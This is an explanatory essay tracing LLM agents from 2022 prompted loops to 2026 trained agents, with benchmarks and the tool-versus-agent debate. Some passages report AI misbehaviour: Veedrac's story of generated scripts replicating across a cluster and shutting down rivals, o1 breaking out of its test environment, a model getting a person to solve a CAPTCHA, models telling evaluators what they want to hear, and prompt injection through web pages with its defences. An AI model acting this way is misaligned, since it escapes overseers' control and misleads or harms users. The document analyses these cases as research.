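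The problems involve coloured blocks on a table. A hand can hold one block at a time and can pick up a block only if nothing is on top of it. The prompt gives these rules, one solved problem, and a new starting position and goal. For example, one solved problem starts with a blue block on an orange one, and the goal is to have the orange block on the blue. The solution unstacks the blue block, puts it down, picks up the orange one and stacks it on the blue. A program then translates each line of the model's plan into a formal action. It checks that every action is legal and that the plan achieves the goal, so nobody has to judge whether the plan looks sensible.

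| Test, 500 problems each | GPT-3 | Instruction-tuned GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Write a valid plan | 0.6% | 5% |
| Write the cheapest plan | 0.2% | 3.2% |
| Replan after an unexpected change | 5.6% | 4.8% |
| Reuse the first part of a plan in the prompt | 0% | 14.4% |
| Repeat a plan when the goals appear in a new order | 77.4% | 76.8% |

The first version of *Large Language Models Still Can't Plan* covered only the original GPT-3. The 2022 workshop version added the instruction-tuned model and BLOOM, an openly available model of about the same size. BLOOM wrote one valid plan in 200 attempts. In a preliminary comparison, 50 people each tried one problem, and 39 of them (78%) produced a valid plan.

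*On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that most problems in the plan-writing test could be solved in eight steps or fewer and none had more than five blocks, yet the models failed every five-block problem. A model that got each step right 95% of the time would succeed on 66% of eight-step plans, so occasional mistakes cannot explain a score of 0.6%.

A published failure from a different test in the set suggests a better explanation. In that test, GPT-3 had to apply the pattern behind a solved example to a new problem, and it succeeded 6.6% of the time. In the failed case, the goal was a tower of seven blocks, and the prompt listed which block should end up on which. GPT-3 stacked the blocks in the order listed, so it put the red block on the blue one and then tried to pick up the blue one from underneath. The solved example built its tower from the bottom up,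 but GPT-3 copied the wording of that solution without following its order.

The tests were hard on the models because they required the whole plan at once, with no feedback when a move was impossible and no prompt to reason first. In an action loop, GPT-3 would at least have received feedback that the blue block could not be moved. The researchers had not tried fine-tuning or better prompts, and they did not claim that language models could never plan. They distinguished their tests from SayCan, which used the language model's scores only as a guide.

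The result is still hard to reconcile with GPT-3's household plans, which annotators had judged correct 78% of the time. Valmeekam and colleagues pointed out that such tests draw on what a model already knows about chores. Thousands of texts describe how to make breakfast in roughly the right order, but a model given a particular pile of blocks has no description of it to draw on and must work out what each move changes. Most of the successful demonstrations of 2022 used tasks that were more like household chores than block problems.

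The group's later tests produced better scores. Given one worked example, GPT-4 solved 34% of 600 problems, but only 4% when the actions and relations had misleading names, which left the underlying problems unchanged. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, tested OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. It did much better, though its success fell as the plans got longer, and the researchers did not consider the gains general or robust. A conventional planning program solved all the disguised problems. The o1 test dates from September 2024, so it is a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

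### From half a minute to a working week

METR has since compared models from 2019 onwards by their 50% time horizon. This is how long a human expert takes on tasks at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. It does not measure how long the model can run on its own.

To calculate it, METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model several times on every task inside a wrapper. (ReAct is one of the wrappers it uses.) As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The curve has this form:

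P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the expert's time, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability of success is one half.

Around the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022, the best models could do tasks that take a person about 30 seconds, according to AI Directory's summary of METR's examples. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 belonged to that generation, and the original GPT-3 could do only shorter tasks.

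Such short horizons are rough estimates. METR notes that very short tasks are harder to design and that reliable human completion times for them are harder to get. When a task takes half a minute, reading the instructions can take up much of that time, and a few seconds' hesitation noticeably changes the result.

The thirty-second figure is a fair indication of what a general model of 2022 could do with software, but not of how well a specialised system could answer an encyclopaedia question. Contractors preferred WebGPT's answers to those of demonstrators who had spent about 15 minutes on each. But OpenAI had fine-tuned WebGPT for that one job and picked the best of 64 attempts, and the contractors were choosing the better of two answers, not checking whether a program ran. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across kinds of work.

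METR published its newest results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles about every 3.6 months. An increase from 30 seconds to 40 hours is about 4,800-fold, or roughly twelve doublings in four years.

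AI time horizons have undoubtedly grown since 2022, but the size of the increase is less exact than it looks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 of METR's tasks and found that those taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than those taking two minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases, and part of the growth since 2022 was in that easier range.

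Long time horizons are also hard to measure. METR's January 2026 task set included 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR (2026) timed people on only five of them and used estimates for the rest. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's November update added much longer tasks, which should help.

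It also added work that a program cannot easily score, and the models did worse on it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The agents of 2022 had likewise done best when the goal was explicit and someone else had already defined success.

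### How good the evidence of 2022 was

Most of the tests suited the system being tested. The SayCan paper proposed 551 skills, but its main tests used only those that already worked well. They left out drawers because the robot could not open them consistently enough. SayCan's 74% success rate therefore applies only to requests made up of its better skills. ReAct also had help in the household game, from solved examples of the same kind of task.

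Some claims rested on very few trials. Ahn and colleagues reported almost no loss in planning performance when people addressed SayCan in Chinese, French or Spanish, but they tested only three requests in each language. The one failure was a French request for help with a spilled Coke. Even the main results have wide margins of error when split by type of request. SayCan's 47% success rate on 15 long requests could easily be off by 25 points in either direction, whereas the margin for ReAct's 500 shopping instructions is about four points.

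Outsiders could check little of this at the time. Google had not released PaLM, the model used for the main results of both SayCan and ReAct. Yao and colleagues partly made up for that by publishing their prompts and a version of ReAct that ran on GPT-3, which let other researchers later test it and disagree about it. Ahn and colleagues released a simulated SayCan with GPT-3 and a robot arm at a table. It used an object detector in place of the learned affordances, so it could demonstrate the idea but not confirm the kitchen results. Outsiders could not rerun ACT-1, but anyone with access to GPT-3 could try natbot.

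These weaknesses mostly made the agents look better than they were, but the experiments also left easy improvements untried. ReAct's main results came from prompting alone. After fine-tuning, even PaLM with 8 billion weights beat every prompting method on PaLM with 62 billion. A low score in 2022 could therefore reflect how little work had gone into the agent as well as the limits of its language model.

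## Did these systems show that predictors are easily made into agents?

The agents of 2022 were brittle, but people on both sides of the old argument about tools and agents still cited them as evidence. They could do so partly because "predictors are easily made into agents" runs together four claims:

- People will want to turn predictors into agents.
- Doing so takes little work.
- The resulting agent is competent.
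- The resulting agent has goals of its own.

Whether an agent is easy to build, whether it is competent, and whether it does more than its prompt asks are separate questions. natbot took Friedman a couple of days to build, but it was unreliable. Cicero played very well, but only after Meta had built a planner and trained several other networks. An agent could also be easy to build and competent yet do only what its prompt asks.

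### Gwern's later reading

After ChatGPT's release, Gwern returned to his 2016 prediction that tools would give way to agents. He was commenting on *AGI isn't just a technology*, an online post about whether calling AI a "technology" hides the possibility that it will act for itself. Another commenter had followed the argument since Karnofsky raised it and had been "almost convinced". But this person wrote that language models showed surprisingly little agency for how intelligent they seemed, and that alignment theorists had not predicted this.

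Gwern answered that the models show "an enormous amount of agency". He said they write plans without being asked and can usefully control robots "without any training whatsoever". He pointed to the early attempt to make GPT-3 run a command line, to live internet access for models like LaMDA, to Adept, and to the plugins that OpenAI later added. He thought people had done all this because agents are so obviously more useful.

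It is hard to dispute that these systems show demand for agents. Hobbyists, a start-up and research groups at Google, DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI all connected models to something they could act on. Many people were evidently tempted to connect a language model to a browser, though Karnofsky had thought that no reasonable person would be tempted to hook a car up to Google Maps. The evidence is biased, however, because people who built agents announced them, while people content with GPT-3's text had nothing to announce. It also comes mostly from developers, so it doesn't show much about how many customers would have paid for an agent in 2022.

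The robots are weaker evidence that predictors are easily made into agents. Gwern is right about the language model, since Google left PaLM's weights unchanged, but the robot's skills took months of human demonstrations. LaMDA also needed fine-tuning to learn when to look things up, and Adept published no success rates.

Gwern also gave a reason, independent of these examples, to expect predictors to be easy to turn into agents. Language models learn from text by people, and people are agents, so he regards the original training as behaviour cloning of agents. On this view, much of the ability to act is already in the predictor before anyone adds a wrapper. ReAct fits this well, since PaLM needed only a few examples to begin searching, drawing conclusions and searching again. Its failures fit less well, because ReAct still got stuck repeating its own thoughts and actions even though human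 writing is full of people giving up on an approach that isn't working.

### A predictor that proposes an agent

In all of Gwern's examples, a person decides to build the agent. In *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, an April 2022 story by the pseudonymous writer Veedrac, a predictor instead proposes an agent in reply to an ordinary question.

The language model in the story is far more capable than any that existed in 2022, but has limits that seem to make it safe. It has no wants and no memory between calls, and each pass through the network is worth perhaps ten seconds of human thought. It doesn't know the date or whom it is working for. A user asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests two online shops. When the user asks for a better way, the model replies with a short script. In outline:

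```
ideas = language_model("list ways to get paperclips by tomorrow")
for each idea in ideas:
    program = language_model("write code for this idea: " + idea)
    run(program)
```

Veedrac argues that the model can produce this script without wanting anything. It only has to recognise that language models can turn ideas into simple programs, and that trying many ideas at once is a good way to get paperclips. The model's prompt describes it as a language model, so a script that calls one is a natural suggestion. It can't know the right command for calling itself, so it makes up a realistic one.

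The user in the story reads the script and does not run it. Veedrac then considers what could have happened if the user had run it. The script might crash, or it might order far too many paperclips. In the dangerous version, one call to the model outputs a suggestion that the programs coordinate, for instance by tracking the time left. To do that, a program has to rebuild the script that launched it, with improvements. More programs spread across the user's computing cluster. One branch starts to record its results in a database, becomes better organised than the others, and shuts them down for efficiency. Together, the programs now pursue paperclips over many steps, though each call to the model is still short and keeps no memory of earlier calls.

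The title's "optimality" means how close an answer is to the best possible one. Veedrac thinks the danger comes from a system that finds very effective answers to a wide range of problems, because an agent is often an effective answer. Telling the model not to call itself would not help much, since it could suggest calling a different model. The agent can be "a bunch of janky generated scripts", as long as it keeps querying something intelligent.

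The first script is not yet an agent by the definition used here, because it runs each program once and sends no results back to the model. Veedrac does call it an agent, since it has a stated goal and a routine for pursuing it. Only the dangerous version has the action loop, and it also contains all the difficult steps. A long series of generated programs has to work, or fail safely, with nobody watching, and the agents of 2022 failed at long series of steps. Even the script printed in Veedrac's essay has an error: a variable loses a letter between two lines, so the second call to the model would receive a blank instead of the idea. Veedrac grants that such code often breaks, so the error doesn't undermine the essay's argument, but an unattended system would have to find and repair errors of this kind.

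One commenter objected that planning and execution cannot be neatly separated, because an agent has to think while it carries out a plan. The commenter found it misleading to imagine a finished plan to which someone then adds agency. Veedrac replied that the story contains no finished plan, since the model produces each step on demand, and that being able to think of a good next action is different from carrying it out.

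Veedrac is right about the logic, since a program can either display a model's suggestions or execute them, using the same model. But the commenter has a good practical point, because sound suggestions often don't lead to successful action. GPT-3's household plans, for example, were sensible but mostly unusable.

Another reader asked why a text predictor would model a mind, let alone notice its own place in a larger one. Veedrac answered that the prompt can supply this information. If it describes a tree of calls working towards a goal, a sensible continuation has to take that description into account, whether or not the model believes it in any sense. This argument requires such a prompt, but the first script's prompt contains much less information, so the story depends on later calls producing better and better descriptions for one another.

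The story's other safeguard is the person who declines to run the code. A commenter mocked this by imagining a hacker proudly announcing a GPT-3 program for using the terminal in plain English. Such programs existed, and the one on GitHub made "yes" the default answer. Veedrac replied that GPT-3's code was not dangerous, and that the warning concerned much stronger models.

None of the 2021 and 2022 systems tested Veedrac's claim, because a person designed each system's loop before the model's first call. But they do make the start of the story easier to believe, because the model needs only to have learned that people build such scripts, and by the end of 2022 people had published several that later models could learn from.

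### Models that use tools but show no drive

The commenter who had disagreed with Gwern replied, "Maybe we understand agency differently." The commenter argued that language models will use tools they are given but show "no discernable drive" to change the world to their liking, and that they react to what they receive and "then go silent again".

OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), by Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu, took a similar position a few months before ChatGPT. It set out a plan to train AI systems that could do most of the work of alignment research, with people reviewing the results. Leike, Schulman and Wu thought language models suited this partly because, "out of the box", they "aren't independent agents" and so do not pursue their own goals in the world. The next paragraph names future versions of WebGPT as a possible basis for these research assistants.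 OpenAI had already made WebGPT into an agent in the sense that it chose actions and responded to their results, so the statement was about the goals of models that nobody had yet adapted, not about whether anyone could put a language model in an action loop.

The plan was more cautious about what happens once people adapt these models. It warned that models might learn to tell their human evaluators what they want to hear. It also conceded that even the least capable models able to help with alignment research might already be too dangerous if poorly aligned.

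The systems of 2021 and 2022 mostly support the view that the models had no goals of their own. ReAct and natbot got their goals from the prompt. If someone replaced "Buy me a new hat" with a request for a restaurant table, the model kept no trace of the earlier goal, because its weights had not changed. Cicero pursued supply centres because of a score that Meta's researchers had chosen. The RL version of WebGPT came closest to a system that might acquire a lasting aim, since its training rewarded the outcome of a long series of actions, but Nakano and colleagues reported no sign of one.

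The experiments are weaker evidence than they may seem that the models had no goals of their own, because hardly anyone was looking for such goals. They measured only success at a task, and a model with a faint preference of its own would have had little opportunity to act on it in a dozen browser commands. A model's inactivity between requests is even weaker evidence, because a language model stops producing text when the program stops calling it. Calling it in an endless loop would keep it active without giving it any drive.

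Some people drew a more hopeful conclusion from the same systems. In *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*, a discussion held 11 years after Karnofsky's critique, one participant recalled a 2017 thought experiment about how hard it is to get a machine to fill a cauldron without flooding the room to make sure it is full. The participant expected that a robot run by a language model would soon just fill the cauldron, with ordinary common sense, and stop if asked. Someone else suggested SayCan as an early example. A third person credited imitation, reasoning that a model that has learned from people's language would follow the request as people mean it, which is to fill the cauldron, not to be as certain as possible that it is full.

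SayCan did interpret loosely worded requests sensibly, but it could not have flooded a room, because its list of skills included nothing like that. Its good behaviour therefore came partly from PaLM's ability to infer what people meant and partly from how little the robot could do.

*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AI systems "tend to get more driven" as developers train them to be more effective. Its examples are from after 2022. OpenAI's o1 broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests, and another OpenAI model thought of a way to get a person to solve a CAPTCHA, the puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. In both cases the model found an unexpected route to a goal that someone had given it, which can be dangerous but is different from having a goal of its own. SayCan, ReAct and natbot cannot show whether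 the page is right about training, because nobody trained their language models on the results of their actions.

### Barak's forklift

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, offered a different picture in *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"* (2023). A person of ordinary strength with a forklift can lift more than a champion weightlifter, so it makes sense to treat strength as a property of the person and the forklift together. Barak thinks of intelligence in the same way, and a predictor can supply a great deal of it without being an agent. If a predictor were given a year's physics papers and asked for the next one, a good enough prediction would be new physics. The agent using the predictor may be a person, or an AI made by prompting or fine-tuning the same predictor.

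Barak's claim is about where such agents' intelligence comes from, not whether people can build them or whether they are useful. He estimates that the original training on text accounts for 99.9% of the computation in a chatbot like GPT-3.5, and that the rest is a light "adapter". He expects this imbalance to last because prediction suits training on a huge scale. Every token in a stored text provides immediate feedback, whereas a system that learns by acting has to wait for the results of its actions, so he argues that nobody could train it for trillions of steps.

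Barak therefore concludes that if most of an agent's intelligence comes from a predictor that others can also use, a future with many agents with competing aims is more likely than one with a single dominant AI. He adds that this might be no safer. The systems of 2022 already shared predictors in this way. PaLM chose kitchen tasks in SayCan and searched Wikipedia in ReAct, and Shameem and Friedman used GPT-3 to shop.

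A reader replied that a predictor "can very easily be turned into an agent", and that competition pushes people to do it. Barak had not disputed either point. The reader also distinguished two meanings of Barak's statement that intelligence and agency are independent. A very intelligent system with little agency is certainly possible, but training a network to accomplish many difficult tasks tends to produce both, so in practice they may often occur together.

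Despite the 99.9% figure, the adapter can contribute much more than 0.1% of what matters, which Barak's metaphor does little to make clear. According to OpenAI's alignment plan, fine-tuning InstructGPT took less than 2% of the computation spent on GPT-3's original training, plus about 20,000 hours of human feedback. Yet people preferred InstructGPT to a model a hundred times its size that had only the original training. A small share of the computation can determine how a system uses everything else it has learned.

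### How thin were the wrappers?

If predictors are easily made into agents, people should not have to add much to them. The systems differed greatly in this respect.

| System | Change to the language model | What people built around it | What chose the next action |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | none; one to six worked examples in the prompt | a few text commands | the language model |
| natbot | none; three worked examples in the prompt | code to turn web pages into text and carry out commands | the language model |
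| WebGPT | fine-tuning on 6,209 demonstrations | a text browser, and a reward model trained on about 16,000 comparisons | the language model |
| SayCan | none; 17 worked examples in the prompt | robot skills learned from 68,000 demonstrations, affordances and known object locations | the language model's score multiplied by the affordance |
| Cicero | fine-tuning on human games with nearly 13 million messages | a planner, networks to predict moves and scores, and filters for messages | the planner |

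ReAct is the best evidence that turning a predictor into an agent takes little work. Its wrapper contained no plan for the task, so PaLM chose every search, move and purchase. The method also worked with GPT-3, so it did not depend on anything peculiar to PaLM. natbot used a similarly thin wrapper to let GPT-3 browse the open web, but without a success rate, it shows only that the loop ran.

ReAct still had help that the table leaves out. Other researchers had already built the household game and the online shop to accept commands and describe results in text, so ReAct needed no equivalent of the work SayCan's team put into cameras, skills and affordances. Verma and colleagues later found that ReAct's examples also had to resemble the task. ReAct therefore supports a narrower claim, that a good predictor is easy to turn into an agent when its environment already works through text and someone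 can show it a similar task. Many tasks people do on computers meet these conditions, but very few kitchen tasks do.

WebGPT took a lot of paid human work, but this doesn't count against the claim, because the demonstrations were not needed to make GPT-3 act. Nine months after WebGPT, Friedman built natbot, which used a prompt to get GPT-3 to operate a browser. OpenAI paid for the human work largely to make the model more competent.

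In SayCan, PaLM chose the steps and a robot carried them out. PaLM needed little preparation to choose sensible steps in a kitchen, but it could choose only among skills the robot already had. SayCan is therefore good evidence that a predictor can direct a robot, but poor evidence that a robot with the necessary skills is easy to build.

Cicero is the weakest evidence that predictors are easily made into agents. A planner chose its moves and gave the language model its intentions, so Meta had built an agent from other parts and added a language model for communication. In Meta's simulated games, Cicero could still play without any messages, though less well. ReAct could not act without its language model, because the rest of the system was only a list of commands.

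Cicero fits Barak's picture badly for the same reason. Most of its skill at Diplomacy came from self-play and planning, and its language model was fairly small. Cicero shows that people wanted agents that could talk and that such an agent could be competent, but it isn't evidence that making an agent talk or perform competently takes little work.

### Disagreements about facts and about a word

Much of the disagreement between Gwern and the commenter is about the word "agency". Both accept that language models use the tools people give them. Gwern calls that agency, while the commenter reserves the word for a drive to change the world. Neither cited a result from a 2022 system that the other would have to deny.

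*AGI isn't just a technology* uses a third meaning, in which a system with "full agency" pursues goals and chooses its own subgoals. ReAct had some agency by the second half of that definition, since it chose to find the area first and then its elevation. But the main example given of a subgoal was preventing people from interfering, and nothing like that appeared in ReAct's tests. *AGI isn't just a technology* also treats agency as a matter of degree, which is more useful here than asking whether a system has it.

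OpenAI's remark about "independent agents" and Barak's remark that GPT is not an agent but can "play one on TV" are also compatible with everything ReAct did. Karnofsky and Tallinn had agreed in 2011 that adding a main loop would probably turn a tool into an agent, so ReAct confirmed a view both sides already largely held.

Other disagreements are about facts. Barak thinks that training on stored data will continue to supply most of an AI system's intelligence, with agents as specialised additions. Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that systems that act and learn from the results will be more intelligent than those that don't. The experiments of 2022 gave mixed evidence. WebGPT's best version learned nothing from its own browsing, and ReAct's main results needed no training. But DeepMind's screen agent improved greatly with RL, and Cicero's planner relied on self-play. Learning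 by acting helped most where a program could score the outcome exactly.

Barak's reader also predicted that enough training on prediction alone would eventually produce agency, especially if the text included records of what earlier versions of the model had done. In 2022 there were few such records to train on. Whether Veedrac's model would really propose an agent, and whether training for effectiveness gives a model aims that outlast its task, are also empirical questions. Answering them requires models that are good at long tasks, including some trained on the results of their own actions.

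## From prompted loops to trained agents, 2023 to 2026

Models trained on the results of their own actions took about two more years to reach the public. In 2023 most developers still relied on prompts. They ran the loops of 2022 on a stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-4, and offered them to far more people.

### Plugins, AutoGPT and function calling

OpenAI announced plugins for ChatGPT on 23 March 2023. A company that wanted ChatGPT to use its service wrote a description of the requests the service accepted, and OpenAI added it to the model's prompt. The model then decided when to send a request. OpenAI's own browsing plugin could only fetch pages, much like WebGPT. Others could do more, such as one from the software company Zapier that could send email from a user's account.

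A week later the game developer Toran Bruce Richards released AutoGPT, a free program that ran GPT-4 in an action loop. The user typed in a role for the model and up to five goals. On each pass, AutoGPT prompted GPT-4 to write its thoughts, a plan and some criticism of itself, followed by one command, such as searching the web, saving a file or running a program. It then executed the command and added the result to the history. This was close to ReAct, but the prompt contained no solved examples because the goals could be anything. Unlike ReAct's actions, AutoGPT's commands could also change files on the user's computer. The user had to approve each command unless they switched on "continuous mode".

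Function calling, which OpenAI introduced in June 2023, removed the need for wrappers to find a command in the model's free text. That search could fail completely, as it did when GPT-4o scored zero in Bhambri and colleagues' ReAct tests. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to recognize when a function would help and reply with its name and arguments in a format that software can read. The developer's program then controlled whether the function ran. Unlike WebGPT, which had learned one browser's commands from thousands of demonstrations, these models could call functions that had not existed when OpenAI trained them.

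### Why AutoGPT usually stalled

AutoGPT drew a lot of interest, but users often reported that it repeated searches, kept adding subgoals or continued after it had what it needed. These reports are anecdotal, but AutoGPT's design explains them fairly well.

The standard GPT-4 accepted about 8,000 tokens at once, which a few web pages can fill. AutoGPT therefore dropped older results from the prompt and tried to retrieve the relevant ones from a separate store. If it didn't retrieve the record of a failed search, GPT-4 could easily run the same search again. The self-criticism helped little, because the same model wrote it from the same incomplete history. A wrapper also had no way to check whether a goal such as "grow my business" had been met, so only the model could decide when the work was finished. At OpenAI's price of three cents per thousand input tokens, a full prompt cost about 24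 cents, and fifty such steps could cost $12 without achieving anything.

GPT-4's training probably also held it back. OpenAI had trained it to predict text and then to give replies that people preferred, which offers little practice at working through dozens of steps and recovering from mistakes.

In *WebArena*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured the weakness. They built working copies of four kinds of website: a shop, a discussion forum, a site for sharing code and a system for managing an online store. A small share of their 812 tasks required more than one site. In one of these, the agent must find Pittsburgh's art museums in an encyclopaedia, plan an efficient route between them on a map and add the route to a file in a code project. For tasks that change something, a program checks the result, for instance by looking for an order in the shop's database, so the agent can use any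 method that produces that result.

The best GPT-4 agent completed 14.41% of the tasks, while people completed 78.24%. Zhou and colleagues suspected that the models lacked, in particular, the ability to explore actively and recover from failure. AutoGPT's users had run into the same problems.

### Teaching a model to place its own tool calls

Possible remedies included a better prompt and further training. *Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, February 2023) described a way to train a model to use tools with only a handful of human examples for each tool. The method started with GPT-J, an openly available model with 6.7 billion weights, and a large collection of ordinary web text.

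Take the sentence "Out of 1400 participants, 400 (or 29%) passed the test." Prompted with a few examples, GPT-J proposes places where a tool call might help, such as `Calculator(400 / 1400)` just before "29%". The wrapper runs the call and gets 0.29. It then measures how well GPT-J predicts the words that follow, with and without this result, and keeps the call only if:

L(without the result) − L(with the call and its result) ≥ τ

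L is the model's prediction error on the next few tokens, with the nearest ones counting most, and τ is a threshold the researchers chose. The error "without the result" is the lower of two values, the error with no call at all and the error with a call but no answer. Here the calculator's result makes "29%" much easier to predict, so the call stays. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-J on the same text with the surviving calls inserted.

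On three collections of arithmetic word problems, Toolformer scored 40%, 29% and 44%. GPT-3, which is about 25 times as large but had no calculator, scored 14%, 10% and 20%. On TriviaQA's quiz questions, GPT-3 scored 66% and Toolformer 49%, even though Toolformer could search Wikipedia. Schick and colleagues attributed Toolformer's lower score partly to their simple search engine and partly to the model's inability to reword a query or look through several results.

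Toolformer could not run an action loop because its training method produced each tool call independently, so the model saw no examples in which one call built on another. The researchers also allowed it at most one call per input to keep it from calling tools endlessly. The training filter scored calls by how much they improved prediction, which is not quite the same as usefulness. For example, it gave a positive score to a search for "Fast train success", which returned irrelevant facts about a pop song that happened to make the next words slightly easier to predict.

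### Rewarding the result of a whole attempt

To learn an action loop, a model needs feedback on where a series of actions led. Developers increasingly got this from reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program or another model could check. In one common method, the model makes several attempts at the same task, and training compares them with one another. The Darwin Agent Team give the formula in *HarnessX* (2026), a paper about agents' wrappers:

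advantage of an attempt = (its reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose a model tries eight times to find a train to Leeds and succeeds twice. Each success earns a reward of 1 and each failure 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training then makes the tokens in the successful attempts more probable and those in the failures less probable, without anyone having to demonstrate the right search or identify which step went wrong.

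If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. The method needs a model that already succeeds sometimes, which is probably one reason it did not produce good general agents from 2021 models.

The tokens include any reasoning that the model writes between its actions. ReAct had relied on example thoughts written by a person, and some of the model's own thoughts led it to make mistakes. This kind of training makes thoughts that tend to precede success more likely, whether or not a person would have written them. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first well-known model to learn long reasoning through reinforcement learning. OpenAI soon applied the approach to browsing.

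### Deep research and WebGPT compared

OpenAI launched deep research in ChatGPT on 2 February 2025. It searches the web for 5 to 30 minutes and writes a report with citations, a task similar enough to WebGPT's to compare how the two were built. The details come from OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) and *Deep Research System Card* (2025).

| | WebGPT, 2021 | Deep research, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
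| Starting model | GPT-3, trained to predict text | an early version of o3, a reasoning model |
| How it learned to browse | copying 6,209 human demonstrations | reinforcement learning on browsing tasks |
| Standard for a good answer | a reward model trained on about 16,000 human comparisons | known correct answers, or written marking schemes |
| Who applied the standard | the reward model | another model that reasons before it grades |
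| Main use of that standard | picking the best of 64 attempts | changing the model's weights |
| Reasoning between actions | none | chain of thought |
| Tools | a text browser | a browser, a file reader and Python |
| Result | a paragraph with references | a long report with citations |

The most important difference may be how answers are judged. WebGPT's contractors judged an answer by extracts the model had chosen, which encouraged it to cite persuasive sources. If a task has a known answer, a model gains nothing by quoting a convincing page that is wrong. Marking schemes for open-ended reports are less reliable, because a grading model has to interpret them and may be fooled.

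Reinforcement learning had added little to WebGPT, and OpenAI left it out of the final system, but it became the central method for deep research. In Sequoia Capital's interview *OpenAI’s Deep Research Team on Why End-to-End Training is the Future*, one of the product's two leads predicted that reinforcement learning on top of existing models would probably be critical to the most powerful agents. That may well be right, but deep research doesn't establish it, because OpenAI also changed nearly everything else about how the system was built and did not publish a version trained only on demonstrations.

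Shunyu Yao, ReAct's first author, was a core contributor, and Noam Brown, who had worked on Cicero, also contributed.

On GAIA, a test of practical questions that require browsing and other tools, deep research answered 67% correctly in a single attempt. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised this to 73%. The model also had some of WebGPT's faults. OpenAI warned that it could confuse rumours with authoritative information and often failed to convey how uncertain it was.

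Wider browsing also exposed agents to prompt injection, a danger the WebGPT paper had hardly discussed. In this kind of attack, a web page contains instructions meant for the model, such as to recommend a certain product or reveal a user's password. OpenAI trained the model to resist such instructions and stopped it from constructing its own web addresses, since an address can carry private data to whoever runs the site. In one small test with images, the attack success rate fell from 18.5% to 2.6%.

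### A trained agent at the screen

Ten days before deep research, OpenAI released Operator, an agent that could act on websites as well as read them. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) describes the model behind it, which combined GPT-4o's ability to interpret images with reasoning learned through reinforcement learning. At each step the model received a screenshot, reasoned about it using earlier screenshots and actions, then clicked, scrolled or typed.

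The agent completed 58.1% of WebArena's tasks, about four times GPT-4's original score. The best earlier agent restricted to a screen, mouse and keyboard had completed 36.2%. But an agent built for web browsing had already reached 57.1%, so the new agent's main advantage over it was that it also worked outside a browser. On OSWorld, which tests the use of a whole computer, the new agent scored 38.1%, compared with 72.4% for people.

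OpenAI also published a few repeated trials, which Adept had not done for ACT-1. The agent put together a shopping list in all ten attempts. In a task much like the Houston search in Adept's video, it found a suitable house in Seattle in only three attempts out of ten. When asked to find a concert hall in London, it succeeded eight times out of ten with hints about the website's filters and three times out of ten without them. Moving the bar of program icons from the left of the screen to the right also improved performance on OSWorld, according to OpenAI's *CUA eval extra information* (2025).

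The company trained the agent to ask for confirmation before actions with outside effects, such as placing an order or sending an email. This restored human approval at the step where Karnofsky had wanted it, although the agent carried out the earlier steps on its own.

### The newest scores

By August 2026, general models had passed the human score on OSWorld. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% and a system called Intelligence-Indeed Agent at 90.2%. Both scores are from a revised version of the test, so the comparison with the human score of 72.4% on the original is approximate.

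Models also score close to the maximum on finding information. BrowseComp asks for facts that are hard to locate online, and OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 91.5% for that model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 90.8%.

Agents have more room to improve on longer tasks, though headline scores can obscure this. GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a harder successor to OSWorld, with partial credit for unfinished work. Steel's leaderboard lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 77.9% with partial credit but only 41.7% when only fully completed tasks count. Anthropic had modified some tasks and the grading, so its result is not directly comparable with OpenAI's. The gap between Anthropic's own two scores is still large, and the lower one matters more to someone who wants a finished job.

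*OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) examined attempts in more detail by dividing more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% by this method, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld, where a program checks only the end state. The remaining failures included misplaced clicks and actions that served no subgoal.

The leading models can now do ordinary office work in a browser with little trouble. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (December 2026) covers 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 each scored 98%, using only screenshots, clicks and keystrokes. Most of their lost points came from two tasks that required following a drawn line.

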